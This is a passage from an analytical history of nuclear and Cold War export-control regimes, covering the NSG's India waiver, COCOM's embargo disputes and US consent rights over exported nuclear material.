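The 2008 waiver for India counted as a consensus decision under the group's procedure because no government maintained an objection. One diplomat told Reuters afterwards that many members had "felt pressured to some extent into a decision by the Americans", and that the announcement met with complete silence. Squassoni's 2008 analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, *Missed Opportunity*, counts more than fifty amendments proposed in August but only about a dozen superficial changes in the final decision. She thought smaller countries were unlikely to hold out for long against the United States, France and Russia, which all expected large benefits, but that they could have secured better terms if Bush and Singh had not been rushing to finish before they left office.

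WILPF also argued that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for weapons, which would breach the NPT's ban on helping a non-nuclear-weapon state towards a bomb. It cited a 1995 agreement among NPT members that new supply arrangements should require full-scope safeguards, and a 1998 Security Council resolution that encouraged states to prevent exports that could assist Indian or Pakistani weapons programmes. The argument about fuel is serious, because India kept its military plants outside inspection. But WILPF went too far in claiming that international law had prohibited the trade until then. The treaty does not make full-scope safeguards a condition of supply, and the suppliers' own commitment to require them was not legally binding.

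Srivastava defends the result on non-proliferation grounds. He argues that India was never going to give up its weapons, and that the deal put 14 of its 22 operating power reactors under permanent safeguards. He expected the share of Indian facilities under safeguards to reach about 90 per cent as new civilian reactors opened. The deal also brought Indian export controls into line with the NSG's. But the Arms Control Association noted at the time that India was not obliged to follow the list of facilities it had informally put forward.

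The objectors gained something from the consensus rule. A majority vote might have passed the American draft in August. Their resistance forced a second meeting, which produced Mukherjee's statement and the duty to meet if one member asked. They also expected the group to adopt a stricter general rule on enrichment exports soon, which helped Washington persuade them to drop the proposed ban on such sales to India.

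They did not get agreement on their main question, which was what suppliers would do if India conducted another nuclear test. The members agreed on wording that New Zealand and India could read in opposite ways. India has not tested since 1998, so suppliers have not had to choose between the two readings.

Before the waiver of 6 September, any member could keep the ban on trade with India by objecting to its removal, but now any member that sells to India can block its return. Individual governments can still stop their own exports, and US law requires American trade to end if India conducts a nuclear test, unless the president intervenes. Squassoni pointed out that the law left American companies less free to trade with India than their competitors.

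The penalties discussed earlier apply to suppliers that want to sell, but in Vienna the United States pressed governments that wanted to refuse. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand apparently held out longest. They have no nuclear power stations and expected little profit from India, so they had no commercial reason to give way.

### Russian fuel and Chinese reactors

The United States spent three years seeking permission for nuclear trade with India. Russia and China took the easier course of relying on their own interpretations of the exceptions to the 1992 rule.

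Russia used the safety exception in early 2001, when it shipped low-enriched uranium to India's two oldest power reactors, at Tarapur. The United States had built the reactors and later cut off their fuel. The exception allowed supply to a country without full-scope safeguards only in exceptional cases, when the goods were essential to the safe operation of an existing, safeguarded plant. Tarapur was under safeguards, and Russia argued that the reactors needed the fuel to run safely. Critics replied that a reactor short of fuel can be shut down, and that if a shortage counts as a safety problem, the exception covers almost any fuel sale.

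The US State Department said in February 2001 that the great majority of NSG members had raised strong concerns with Russia in December about its shipment of nuclear fuel to India, which they regarded as inconsistent with Russia's commitments. Russia delivered the fuel anyway. It lost some goodwill but faced no collective penalty, since it could have vetoed one. The criticism may still have had an effect, because in 2004 Russia declined to provide more fuel and cited its obligations to the group. In 2006, after Washington had begun to promote its own deal with India, Russia invoked the safety exception again and resumed supplies.

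China relied on the exception for old contracts. If a country joined the group after 1992, the full-scope rule applied only to agreements it concluded after joining. When China joined in 2004, it had already built Pakistan one power reactor at Chashma, in Punjab, and had contracted for a second, so the exception covered both. In 2010 China confirmed plans for two more reactors at the same site and said that an earlier cooperation agreement with Pakistan covered them. American officials replied that when China joined, it had not included these two among the projects it told the group it would continue.

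The other members could not settle the dispute, because no one outside the two governments could check a claim based on an unpublished agreement, and a formal finding against China would have needed China's consent. The United States objected and several members asked for explanations, but China completed both reactors and then built two much larger ones near Karachi. All four are under IAEA safeguards, although Pakistan's military plants are not. The sales drew recurring criticism at NSG meetings and damaged China's credibility somewhat as a member that keeps to the rules, but they also brought China export orders and strengthened its ties with Pakistan.

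The India waiver had made it harder to press China, because two years earlier the United States had persuaded the group to set the same rule aside for a partner of its own. American officials could point out that they had asked the group first and that India had accepted conditions in return. But the comparison also gives suppliers a reason not to ask, since any of 44 other governments can veto a request to change a rule, but they can only complain about a generous reading of an existing exception. The consensus rule therefore does much more to protect the text of the guidelines than to control how members apply it.

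### The 2011 rule on enrichment and reprocessing

The NSG took nearly three more years to agree on the stricter rule that the 2008 objectors had been led to expect. Rice had promised Berman that the United States would make this rule its "highest priority" at an NSG meeting in November 2008. Members agreed on it in the Netherlands in June 2011. The discovery of A.Q. Khan's black market in nuclear technology had started the debate, which World Politics Review's *NSG's India Waiver Highlights Flawed U.S. Approach* says lasted seven years.

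The new rule went beyond the old promise of restraint. Under it, a buyer of enrichment or reprocessing technology should belong to the NPT and have either an Additional Protocol in force or a comparable arrangement. The second option accommodated Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other's nuclear facilities through a joint agency and have an agreement with the IAEA. Both were members and could have blocked a rule that disqualified them. The requirement to belong to the NPT excluded India, which was entitled to consultation under the waiver but was not a member and so could not block the rule.

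Indian newspapers and opposition parties called the decision a reversal of the waiver. US officials assured India that they remained committed to full civil nuclear cooperation. The members gave up little, which may be why they could agree. Few governments had been willing to sell such plants anyway, and no supplier cancelled a major Indian contract because of the decision. In *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, Argentina's ambassador Tropepi (2026) told the NPT review conference on behalf of the NSG's chair that in 2024 the members had endorsed a five-year review of enrichment technology and commercial practice, which recommended no change to the guidelines' special arrangements for enrichment exports.

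### India's application to join

India applied for membership in May 2016, and Pakistan applied soon afterwards. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, under a procedure the group adopted at Lucerne in 1993, members must reach a consensus before they invite a new state, and the new state must accept the guidelines in full. Members also consider whether the applicant belongs to the NPT or an equivalent regional treaty.

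The June 2016 plenary in Seoul ended without inviting India to join. China wanted India to sign the NPT and called for common criteria for all applicants outside the treaty. The News International's *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest*, written from a Pakistani point of view, names Switzerland and Austria as doubters at that stage too. It adds that the United States, which had "arm-twisted" other states into the waiver, now had limited leverage. According to the Indian news site ThePrint, American officials later argued that India met all the qualifications and that only China's veto kept it out.

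China's refusal caused some friction with India and the United States but had no consequences for China within the group, and India was still not a member ten years later. Exclusion did India limited harm, because the waiver already lets it buy reactors and fuel. India also follows the guidelines voluntarily. Membership would give it a vote on future rules, including any that affect its own trade. It would also let India veto Pakistan's admission, which helps to explain why China links the two applications.

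In 2008 China was among the last members to hesitate over India's waiver, but let it through. The voting rule was the same in 2016, but China was stronger and India was asking for a permanent seat rather than access to trade. American pressure could overcome the reluctance of Austria or Ireland, but not China's determined objection. Every member formally has the same veto, but these cases suggest that small members can use it to delay a decision and change its wording, while large members can block the decision altogether.

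### Resentment outside the group

Article IV of the NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of some 120 mostly developing countries, has long complained at NPT conferences that undue restrictions on such exports persist. It wants control arrangements to be transparent and open to all states. Iran goes further, arguing that an exclusive club of suppliers denies technology to treaty members by imposing conditions that the treaty does not contain. Suppliers answer that Article IV protects only peaceful use, and that Iran concealed an enrichment programme from inspectors.

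The NPT partly supports each side. It does not entitle a country to buy from any particular supplier, and a supplier may refuse a sale for its own reasons. But most NPT members had no say in the trigger list or the enrichment rule, although both affect what they can buy. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) notes that the balance between the treaty's aims of disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful use has long been contentious.

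The NSG's waiver let India buy reactors and fuel on the open market without accepting full-scope safeguards, which treaty members had accepted partly in return for civil nuclear technology. Non-aligned governments that criticised the NSG for being too strict with treaty members could now also criticise it for being too generous to a state outside the treaty. The Loop's *Rebuilding nuclear credibility through fair energy access* reports appeals from African and Latin American countries for fairer access to civilian technology, and calls on the NSG to judge new members by transparent technical criteria.

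The Nuclear Suppliers Group has responded mainly with publicity and outreach. Its slides for the 2026 NPT review conference describe its lists as a "global good" and its rules as a common, non-discriminatory standard that permits as much legitimate trade as possible. Officials held a workshop with industry in April 2024 and a seminar for African states during the 2025 plenary. They also cite the final document of the 2010 review conference, which encouraged all NPT members to draw on multilaterally agreed guidelines when writing their own controls. Many states outside the group have done so, which indicates that they find its lists useful, even if they resent how the group writes them.

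Outsiders can now read the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules, attend its briefings and copy its lists into national law, but they cannot see notices of refused licences or the discussions behind a decision. They therefore cannot check the group's claim that almost all refusals concern countries with unsafeguarded programmes. The standard is also hard to call non-discriminatory, because the group has waived its main condition for one named country.

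### The group since the invasion of Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine both belong to the NSG, and neither left after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. The group still holds annual plenaries and agreed on changes to its lists in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Every change required the consent of both Russia and the governments arming Ukraine. These governments can still agree on technical details such as the turboexpander amendment, although Russia has blocked other proposed entries. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa have chaired the group since the review conference of August 2022, and Argentina is now in its second term.

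Political subjects have become harder for the group to handle in public. In Seoul in 2016, members jointly condemned North Korea's nuclear test of that January. The July 2025 plenary in Cape Town marked the group's fiftieth anniversary. *Chair's Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (DIRCO, 2025), the public record issued by South Africa's foreign ministry, names no country of concern and mentions only that members "exchanged perspectives on the current global geopolitical environment". After the 2015 plenary, the group issued a public statement in its own name (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2015). The switch to a chair's statement may mean that members could not agree on a common text, though the title alone does not prove it.

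The Nuclear Suppliers Group's members did agree on a declaration in 2026, at a two-day plenary in Buenos Aires. It reaffirmed strict export controls, cooperation on peaceful uses and decision-making by consensus. Japan raised Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Iran's nuclear activities and North Korea's weapons, according to VOA's Korean-language report *일본, 핵공급국그룹 총회서 북한 핵·미사일 문제 제기*. The declaration does not mention any specific country.

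The NPT review conference, a wider body that also seeks consensus, did worse. Its 2026 meeting in New York ended on 22 May after four weeks of talks without an agreed document, the third failure in a row after 2015 and 2022. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators removed a reference to Iran's "non-compliance" and expressions of concern about North Korea's programme, but still could not agree on the remaining text.

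Review conferences have given suppliers' rules wider backing, as in 1990 and 2010. A Zangger Committee working paper (2025) proposed language for the final document of the 2026 conference. All 39 committee members sponsored the paper, including China, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, but the conference adopted no final document.

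## COCOM: a shared embargo led by one dominant supplier

COCOM, like the NSG, could adopt a rule only if no member objected. But the United States could still pressure its partners, first through aid and later through technology they wanted to buy.

### Rules without a treaty

The committee, which met in Paris, began work on 1 January 1950. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, doubted in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) that COCOM's members had ever put their agreement in writing. Members had no legal duty to take part or to follow a decision, and the committee could not punish anyone. Secrecy made it easier for some governments to belong. West German officials told the Office that COCOM would probably collapse if national parliaments had to ratify it, because governments would then have to defend the embargo in public.

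COCOM's seven founders were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Spain and Australia joined in the 1980s, bringing the total to seventeen. Sweden and Switzerland stayed outside to protect their neutrality, but they usually avoided sales that would cause a serious quarrel with members.

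COCOM kept one list for munitions, one for atomic energy and one for industrial goods. Members rarely disagreed about the first two. The industrial list covered dual-use items such as computers and jet engines, divided into three grades. Members needed the committee's permission to sell goods in the top grade to communist countries. They could sell goods in the middle grade up to a fixed quantity, and those in the lowest grade if they monitored how the buyer used them. The lists were officially secret, but the published American list marked the items that the United States controlled alone, so a careful reader could infer which items COCOM controlled.

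COCOM members had to agree unanimously to add an item to the list, remove it or allow an exception. Any member could protect trade by keeping a new item off the list, but once the item was listed, any member could uphold the embargo by blocking its removal or a particular sale. A government therefore had good reason to think carefully before agreeing to list something its own companies made.

When a company wanted to sell an embargoed item, its government asked the committee for a one-time exception. Delegates considered these requests weekly. The Office of Technology Assessment's figures show how delegates handled these requests in the 1970s.

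| Year | Requests considered | Approved | Refused | Value of approved sales (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 119 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 185 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 162 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 214 |

Governments withdrew the remaining requests or were still waiting for an answer. In 1967 the approved sales had been worth only $11 million. The United States had a reputation as the strictest member, yet it submitted between two-fifths and half of the successful requests, largely because its companies led the world in computers. It was also the member most likely to object, opposing 30 of the 31 requests that the committee refused in 1977.

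The low refusal rate makes the committee look more permissive than it was. In 1976 governments withdrew 36 requests worth $187 million, more than the value of all the sales approved that year, and some companies presumably never applied. But some governments kept awkward cases away from the committee. Britain discussed its proposed sale of Harrier jets to China with other governments at the highest level instead. A member could also declare a "national interest exception" and go ahead after a refusal, which happened about a dozen times in thirty years.

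The procedure depended on exporters telling their governments what they were selling, and on those governments telling COCOM. The CIA's *COCOM Book Cable* (2008), a note from the early 1980s that the agency later released, calls this dependence perhaps the greatest limitation on the committee's effectiveness.

### American aid and American parts

In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the value of the region's trade with Eastern Europe. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. Washington never used its power under the Battle Act to cut off an ally's aid. If COCOM had approved an exception, the president could cite it to justify continuing the aid. The Office of Technology Assessment could not tell whether the threat alone had been enough or whether American officials had preferred to avoid a confrontation.

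The embargo list followed a similar path. According to an estimate reproduced by the Office, it grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. It fell to 170 in August 1954 and 118 in July 1958, then settled at around 150 from the late 1960s. The cuts between 1952 and 1958 may reflect shrinking American aid, which gave Washington less leverage over its allies, or a weaker sense of danger after the Korean War ended and relations with Moscow improved. The figures cannot separate the two effects.

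The clearest break of that decade was over China. During the Korean War the members had set up a special committee, ChinCom, and applied stricter rules to China than to the Soviet Union. In 1957 Britain dropped the extra restrictions, most other members followed, and ChinCom stopped operating separately. The United States kept its own embargo on China for more than a decade afterwards. The committee made decisions unanimously but had no means of enforcing them, so it could not hold members to an old decision once several of them no longer wanted it.

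After aid declined, the United States still had leverage through its technology. It claimed legal control over American goods even after a foreign company had bought them. A French manufacturer that wanted to resell an American component to the Soviet bloc needed a new licence from the Commerce Department, as though it were an American exporter. The delays were long, and American controls covered more than the COCOM list did. German officials also complained that Washington's decisions were unpredictable. In July 1978 President Carter stopped Sperry-Univac from selling a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS, but he reversed his policy nine months later. The contract eventually went to a French firm.

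The allies often suspected that American companies benefited from all this, and an earlier quarrel had left the same suspicion. In November 1962 the United States tried to stop sales of wide steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. It took the matter to NATO because it knew Britain would refuse in COCOM. West Germany made its companies cancel their contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan did not prevent similar sales. The pipeline was finished about a year late, and the Soviets expanded their own pipe industry. George Ball, a senior American diplomat at the time, recalled that the Soviet ambassador later thanked him for making the Soviet Union independent of foreign suppliers.

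### The Siberian pipeline

By 1981 Western European companies had contracts to equip a much larger project, a gas pipeline some 3,000 miles long from Siberia. *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold, 1982), a briefing for Congress, put its planned exports at 40 billion cubic metres a year, which would triple Soviet gas deliveries to Western Europe. The Reagan administration feared that Moscow could threaten to cut off the gas in a crisis and would spend the income on Western technology. European governments wanted to depend less on OPEC oil, and their engineering companies needed the orders in a recession.

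COCOM gave Washington little help. France declined even to submit a sale of control electronics for the pipeline, arguing that it was not strategic. After Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan blamed Moscow and banned American exports of oil and gas transmission equipment to the Soviet Union. The ban stopped General Electric from shipping rotors for the turbines that John Brown of Britain, Nuovo Pignone of Italy and AEG-Kanis of West Germany were building to drive gas along the line. But the French company Alsthom-Atlantique held a licence to make the same rotors, so the Europeans had another possible source.

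On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to equipment made abroad. Foreign subsidiaries of American companies now needed US permission to sell oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, even if the equipment had no American content. The new rules also covered foreign products made with American technical data, if the manufacturer paid royalties for the data or had agreed to follow US export rules. They applied regardless of when the data had left the United States, and even to contracts already signed. The Commerce Department estimated that the measures affected about 13 licensees and 7 subsidiaries.

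In August 1982, the European Communities formally protested in *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* that the measures were unlawful. International law generally lets a state regulate conduct on its own territory and the conduct of its nationals abroad. The European Communities argued that a company registered in Europe was European even if Americans owned it, and that "goods and technology do not have any nationality". They also pointed out that the United States had its own law against foreign governments' attempts to enlist American companies in boycotts.

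Washington had weakened its case by relying on the foreign policy part of its export law instead of the national security part. That made it difficult to invoke the principle that a state may act against foreign conduct that threatens its safety. Perlow (1983), in *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit*, thought an American court might uphold the June rules as domestic law but had little doubt that they broke international law when applied to companies in Europe.

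On 22 July France announced that its companies must honour their contracts, and Italy said two days later that its contracts would stand. In early August Britain used its Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980 to order four companies, including John Brown, to deliver. Despite the French announcement, Dresser Industries of Dallas told its French subsidiary to stop work on 21 compressors. The French government then requisitioned the subsidiary's services under a 1959 law and ordered it to finish the work.

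Three compressors left Le Havre on 26 August after French police supervised the loading. The Commerce Department immediately barred Dresser France and Creusot-Loire, another contractor, from receiving any American goods or technology. Within two weeks the administration limited the ban to oil and gas equipment, fearing that a full ban would ruin John Brown and embarrass Margaret Thatcher, a close ally. As other deliveries left Europe, it imposed the narrower ban on John Brown and Nuovo Pignone, and in October on AEG-Kanis and other German firms. According to Perlow, the US commerce secretary estimated that four of the companies would each lose between $75 million and $600 million in sales over three years. American companies would lose about $600 million.

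A Dutch court reached a similar conclusion about American jurisdiction in a private dispute. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of an American corporation, had agreed to supply a French company with 2,400 strings of geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground. According to Quimbee's summary of the case, the terms of delivery named the Soviet Union, and Sensor later pulled out because its American ownership required it to follow the embargo. On 17 September 1982, in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV*, the court in The Hague rejected Sensor's ownership, American security and effects inside the United States as grounds for the American rule, and ordered Sensor to deliver. A European subsidiary could now be penalised in the United States for making a sale that a court at home had ordered.

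Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November and announced a "substantial agreement" with the allies to restrict credit to the Soviet bloc and to sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives. Three hours later France said it was not a party to the agreement. It had always maintained that the sanctions were illegal and that Washington should drop them without getting anything in return.

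The administration had predicted a delay of up to two years. Edward Hewett of the Brookings Institution told a Senate subcommittee in July 1982 that the embargo by itself was unlikely to delay the pipeline much, because Soviet factories could combine European turbines with their own. By September the Soviet Union reported that a plant in Leningrad had assembled its first large turbine.

US penalties were a real threat to companies, and Dresser France would have obeyed if Paris had not ordered it otherwise. But European governments could impose penalties too, and in the terms of the supplier's inequality, they expected little harm from the sale and had a large profit at stake. To stop the sale, the United States would have had to threaten these governments, its military allies, with something they feared more than losing the pipeline.

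### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The other major crisis concerned goods that every member had agreed to control. In 1981 a Soviet importer, working with KGB agents and trading companies, approached Toshiba Machine of Japan to buy computer-controlled machines that could mill large pieces of metal into submarine propellers. The company agreed, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, calibrated the machines so that the propellers would make very little noise. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad.

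Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests but, Lind and Mastanduno report, changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling the Soviet Union similar equipment in breach of COCOM's rules. The French authorities later said that those machines were only "slightly above" the permitted limits and that the committee "did not work very well". Toshiba's decision is an example of how one sale weakens the next supplier's reason to refuse.

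COCOM's procedures did not stop the deal. In 1987 American analysts noticed the quieter submarines and found advanced propeller designs on them, which an investigation traced to the two companies. Bown's *The Return of Export Controls* (2023) describes what followed. On 1 July nine members of Congress smashed Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn. Toshiba dismissed executives and apologised in newspaper advertisements. Japanese courts imposed a fine of about $15,000, while the Toshiba group had annual revenues of $17 billion.

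Pressure from Congress also led to an independent investigation in Norway, which found that Kongsberg had worked since the early 1970s with machine-tool companies in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain to sell potentially dangerous equipment to the Soviet Union. Those governments had to open their own inquiries, which uncovered further offences.

In August 1988 Reagan signed a trade act that punished both companies, though less severely than many in Congress had wanted. A full ban would have deprived the American armed forces of useful equipment, including Kongsberg's Penguin missiles. The act let the government ban imports from any foreign company that broke COCOM's rules in future, or refuse to buy from it. The attorney general could also sue for the cost of restoring American military readiness. One estimate put the cost of new submarine-tracking equipment in the Toshiba case at $8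 billion. The act also set up a process for removing many of the controls that only the United States applied.

In 1982 the United States had punished companies for breaking an American rule that their governments rejected, and those governments protected them. In 1987 the companies had broken a rule that Japan and Norway had accepted, so it was much harder for either government to defend them. But Bown sees a danger in heavier penalties. Adding an item to the list requires unanimity, so an ally that fears the penalties can refuse. Heavier penalties may therefore improve compliance with the existing list but keep new items off it.

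### Estimates of the effect

By the early 1980s the KGB had about a thousand officers around the world trying to obtain Western technology. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director, John McMahon, said that Soviet intelligence had supplied about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. The agency also found that weak enforcement had helped the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits. These findings show that the embargo leaked badly, but the 75 per cent is a share of what the Soviet Union obtained, not a measure of how much more it would have bought if Western companies had been free to sell. The need for so much spying suggests that the technology was often difficult to buy.

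Using documents from a KGB source code-named Farewell, the Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. But in 1978 Maurice Mountain, who ran the department's export control programme, thought that controls had contributed to an electronics lead of only about two to five years. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, though they may measure different things, such as laboratory knowledge and weapons in service. The department was also arguing for stricter controls in the 1980s, which gave it an interest in a large estimate of the losses.

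Philip Hanson, an economist who studied Soviet purchases of Western technology, judged in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it helped to delay progress. He also explained that equipment that did arrive often failed to spread because factory managers had to meet production quotas and gained little from trying anything new. At one chemical plant, managers made the British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify how many hands to use and which way to turn the valve.

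These weaknesses make COCOM's contribution difficult to isolate. An economy that struggled to copy a machine would have lagged with or without an embargo. Officials in West Germany, France and Japan told the Office of Technology Assessment in the late 1970s that abolishing COCOM would make only a small difference. They would still have controlled military exports themselves, and the Soviet Union had few goods to sell in exchange for imports. Hanson's "probably" seems about as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

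### Whether controls expand, leak and divide allies

Lind and Mastanduno trace the growth of control lists to the overlap of civilian and military technology, to presidents who use export bans to respond to unrelated crises, and to politicians who attack any official who seems lenient. In 1976 an advisory panel to the Pentagon recommended controlling manufacturing know-how as well as finished products. It even favoured limits on ordinary computers, on the grounds that their wide use would improve the Soviet Union's "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in 1979 in trucks built at a factory with Western equipment, American politicians treated such equipment sales as dangerous, though they had previously seemed harmless.

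COCOM's consensus rule seems to have restrained the expansion of controls that the United States wanted, although American law allowed expansion outside the committee. The shared list was about half as long in 1976 as in 1952, though the number of entries does not show how broad each one was. The CIA's note describes a gradual loosening up to 1979. Some allies objected that they had no legal power to control know-how. When Washington tried to reverse the trend, it had to bargain over each entry. *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc*, a press report of July 1984, describes negotiations over a list of 100 American requests. William Root, who had resigned from the State Department the year before, complained that Washington opened with unrealistic demands and so lost credibility with governments whose cooperation was voluntary.

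The evidence for leakage is much stronger, and the leaks came from the United States as well as Europe. American and West German companies helped to build the most advanced Soviet semiconductor plant. The Nixon administration allowed Bryant Grinder, an American company, to sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, and the sale probably helped to improve Soviet missile guidance. Lind and Mastanduno think American requests for exceptions encouraged other members to ask for more of their own.

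The embargo also divided the allies. Thatcher said the pipeline sanctions had left Britain "deeply wounded by a friend", and the French foreign minister warned that they could mark the beginning of the end of the Atlantic alliance. But the members later strengthened the committee. High-level meetings in 1983 and 1985 dealt with goods diverted in transit, the export of know-how, and the committee's shortage of staff and equipment in Paris. According to the National Academies panel, several governments tightened their licensing and enforcement as a result.

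COCOM lasted 45 years, including more than three decades after American aid had largely disappeared as a source of leverage. Its members were military allies who feared the same enemy, and trade with the Warsaw Pact never exceeded 10 per cent of their total trade. The list also gave Japan a convenient reason to refuse Chinese requests for military goods, and some West German officials valued it because they thought it kept Japanese exporters careful. Lind and Mastanduno accept that conditions were favourable, but argue that quarrels and violations were serious even so. They are therefore doubtful about any embargo against a country that matters more to its suppliers' trade.

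After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, COCOM's members no longer had a shared threat or an agreed target, and the governments they had tried to keep weak were becoming customers and possible partners. COCOM stopped operating on 31 March 1994. According to The IT Law Wiki, the members kept its last control list in force until they could agree on a successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement.

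## US consent rights over nuclear material already sold abroad

Governments that bought American nuclear exports had usually accepted American conditions before the sale, whereas European governments could reject the pipeline sanctions of 1982 because they had never agreed to them. The United States exported reactors and fuel under bilateral agreements that generally required the buyer to get American approval before transferring spent fuel to another country or reprocessing it to extract the plutonium. This right of prior consent could give Washington influence long after the sale, because spent fuel remains a source of plutonium for decades.

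American officials made little use of their consent rights at first. *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the "Timely Warning" Standard* (Greenberg, 2019), a legal history of the policy, calls the early practice "haphazard at best". Customers asked for consent on a form called MB-10, and officials almost always gave it.

### What the 1978 Act required

In early 1978, soon after the NSG's members sent their guidelines to the IAEA, the U.S. Congress passed the *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978*, which set nine conditions for any new cooperation agreement. The buyer had to keep safeguards on everything it received, and on any plutonium it made with those goods, for as long as it held them. If it had no nuclear weapons, it also had to accept full-scope safeguards. It had to promise to guard the material against theft and never to use it for explosives or other military purposes.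 It needed American approval to retransfer the material, to reprocess or enrich it, and to store separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium at a given site. The United States could demand the goods back if the buyer exploded a nuclear device or ended its safeguards. Any plant the buyer built with sensitive American technology came under the same terms.

The president could exempt an agreement from a condition if including it would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or endanger security. The conditions remain in the U.S. Code, in the section titled *Cooperation with other nations*.

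The Act also changed the terms for customers that already had agreements. Full-scope safeguards became a condition of export for licence applications filed more than 18 months after the Act, and for shipments due to begin after 24 months. A country could lose its fuel supply even if its original agreement required safeguards on only one reactor. The president could override an NRC refusal to grant a licence, but Congress then had 60 days to block the export. The president also had to begin renegotiating existing agreements immediately to add the new conditions.

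Before approving reprocessing, the secretaries of energy and state had to judge that it would not significantly increase the risk of proliferation "beyond that which exists at the time that approval is requested". They had to give most weight to whether the United States would have "timely warning" of any diversion, well before the country could turn the material into a bomb. Congress was to receive a report on each approval. A milder version of the test applied to plants that had already processed power-reactor fuel.

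One provision of the Act, aimed at other suppliers, required the United States to stop nuclear exports to any country that agreed to transfer reprocessing technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state, unless an international arrangement that Washington supported allowed the transfer or the president waived the ban. In the supplier's inequality, this added a penalty for selling. The Act also offered a reward for restraint by directing the president to negotiate an international fuel authority and propose a stockpile that could run about a hundred large reactors for a year. The fuel authority was never created.

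### How an obligation follows the fuel

Officials call nuclear material "obligated" to a country that holds rights over it under an agreement, even if the material was mined elsewhere. In the 1980s Japan bought almost no American uranium but had most of its uranium enriched in the United States. Milhollin, director of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, told Congress that more than 80 per cent of Japan's plutonium was subject to American control as a result (*Testimony*, 1988).

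Uranium from different sellers gets mixed in processing plants, so governments track quantities rather than individual atoms. Companies can even exchange the obligations attached to their material without moving it. In *Nuclear Material* (2016), GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted 817 such exchanges by American facilities. Commercial licensees made 802 of them, mainly to meet customers' demand and avoid the cost and risk of transport.

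The 1995 agreement between the United States and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, limits US consent rights over plutonium through a rule it calls "proportionality" (*Agreement for cooperation in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy*, Official Journal of the European Communities, 1996). If American-obligated fuel goes into a reactor that was not supplied under the agreement, the consent rights cover only a share of the plutonium, equal to the obligated fuel's share of all the fuel used to make it.

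In an example with invented numbers, a European reactor uses 20 tonnes of fuel, 5 of which carry an American obligation, and the spent fuel contains 200 kilograms of plutonium. Because a quarter of the fuel is obligated, a quarter of the plutonium, or 50 kilograms, is too.

| Who supplied the reactor | US-obligated fuel | Plutonium produced | Plutonium under US consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another country | 5 of 20 tonnes | 200 kg | 50 kg |
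| Another country | None | 200 kg | None |
| The United States, under the agreement | 5 of 20 tonnes | 200 kg | 200 kg |
| The United States, under the agreement | None | 200 kg | 200 kg |

The ratio does not apply to reactors that the United States supplied under the agreement, because the agreement covers all plutonium made in them. Their owners therefore cannot reduce American control by buying fuel elsewhere, as the owner of a European reactor can.

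The obligation continues after reprocessing. If a company puts the 50 kilograms of plutonium into fuel for another European reactor, the operator must run that reactor only for peaceful purposes while it uses that fuel. The obligation ends when the material leaves Euratom's jurisdiction, becomes unusable for nuclear purposes or is practically irrecoverable. Several countries may hold rights over the same material, for instance if one mined the uranium and another enriched it.

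### Tokai and Japan's advance consent

The first major dispute over these rights began before the Act passed. In April 1977 President Carter announced a policy against reprocessing, which also ended American plans for commercial plants, according to Stewart. Japan had just completed a pilot reprocessing plant at Tokai-mura and needed American consent to run it on fuel of US origin. An American policy paper released by the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified files, explains why the Japanese felt strongly about the issue. Japan imported 75 per cent of its energy from Middle Eastern oil states and considered the plant essential to reducing that dependence.

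Washington wanted Japan to modify the plant to make its product harder to use in weapons. Experts from both countries met there from 27 June to 11 July. Mike Mansfield, the American ambassador, called the dispute the most critical issue between the two countries, and a National Security Archive document records that Carter promised Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda he would personally help find a compromise. At the end of August, Carter agreed to let the plant start without modification.

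In return, Japan accepted a limit of 99 tonnes of spent fuel and agreed to store the plutonium for an initial two years instead of converting it to reactor fuel. It also shared the American view that recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors was not yet ready for commercial use, according to *Nuclear fuel cycle in Japan*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The United States obtained the limit and the delay within five months but did not get the plant changed.

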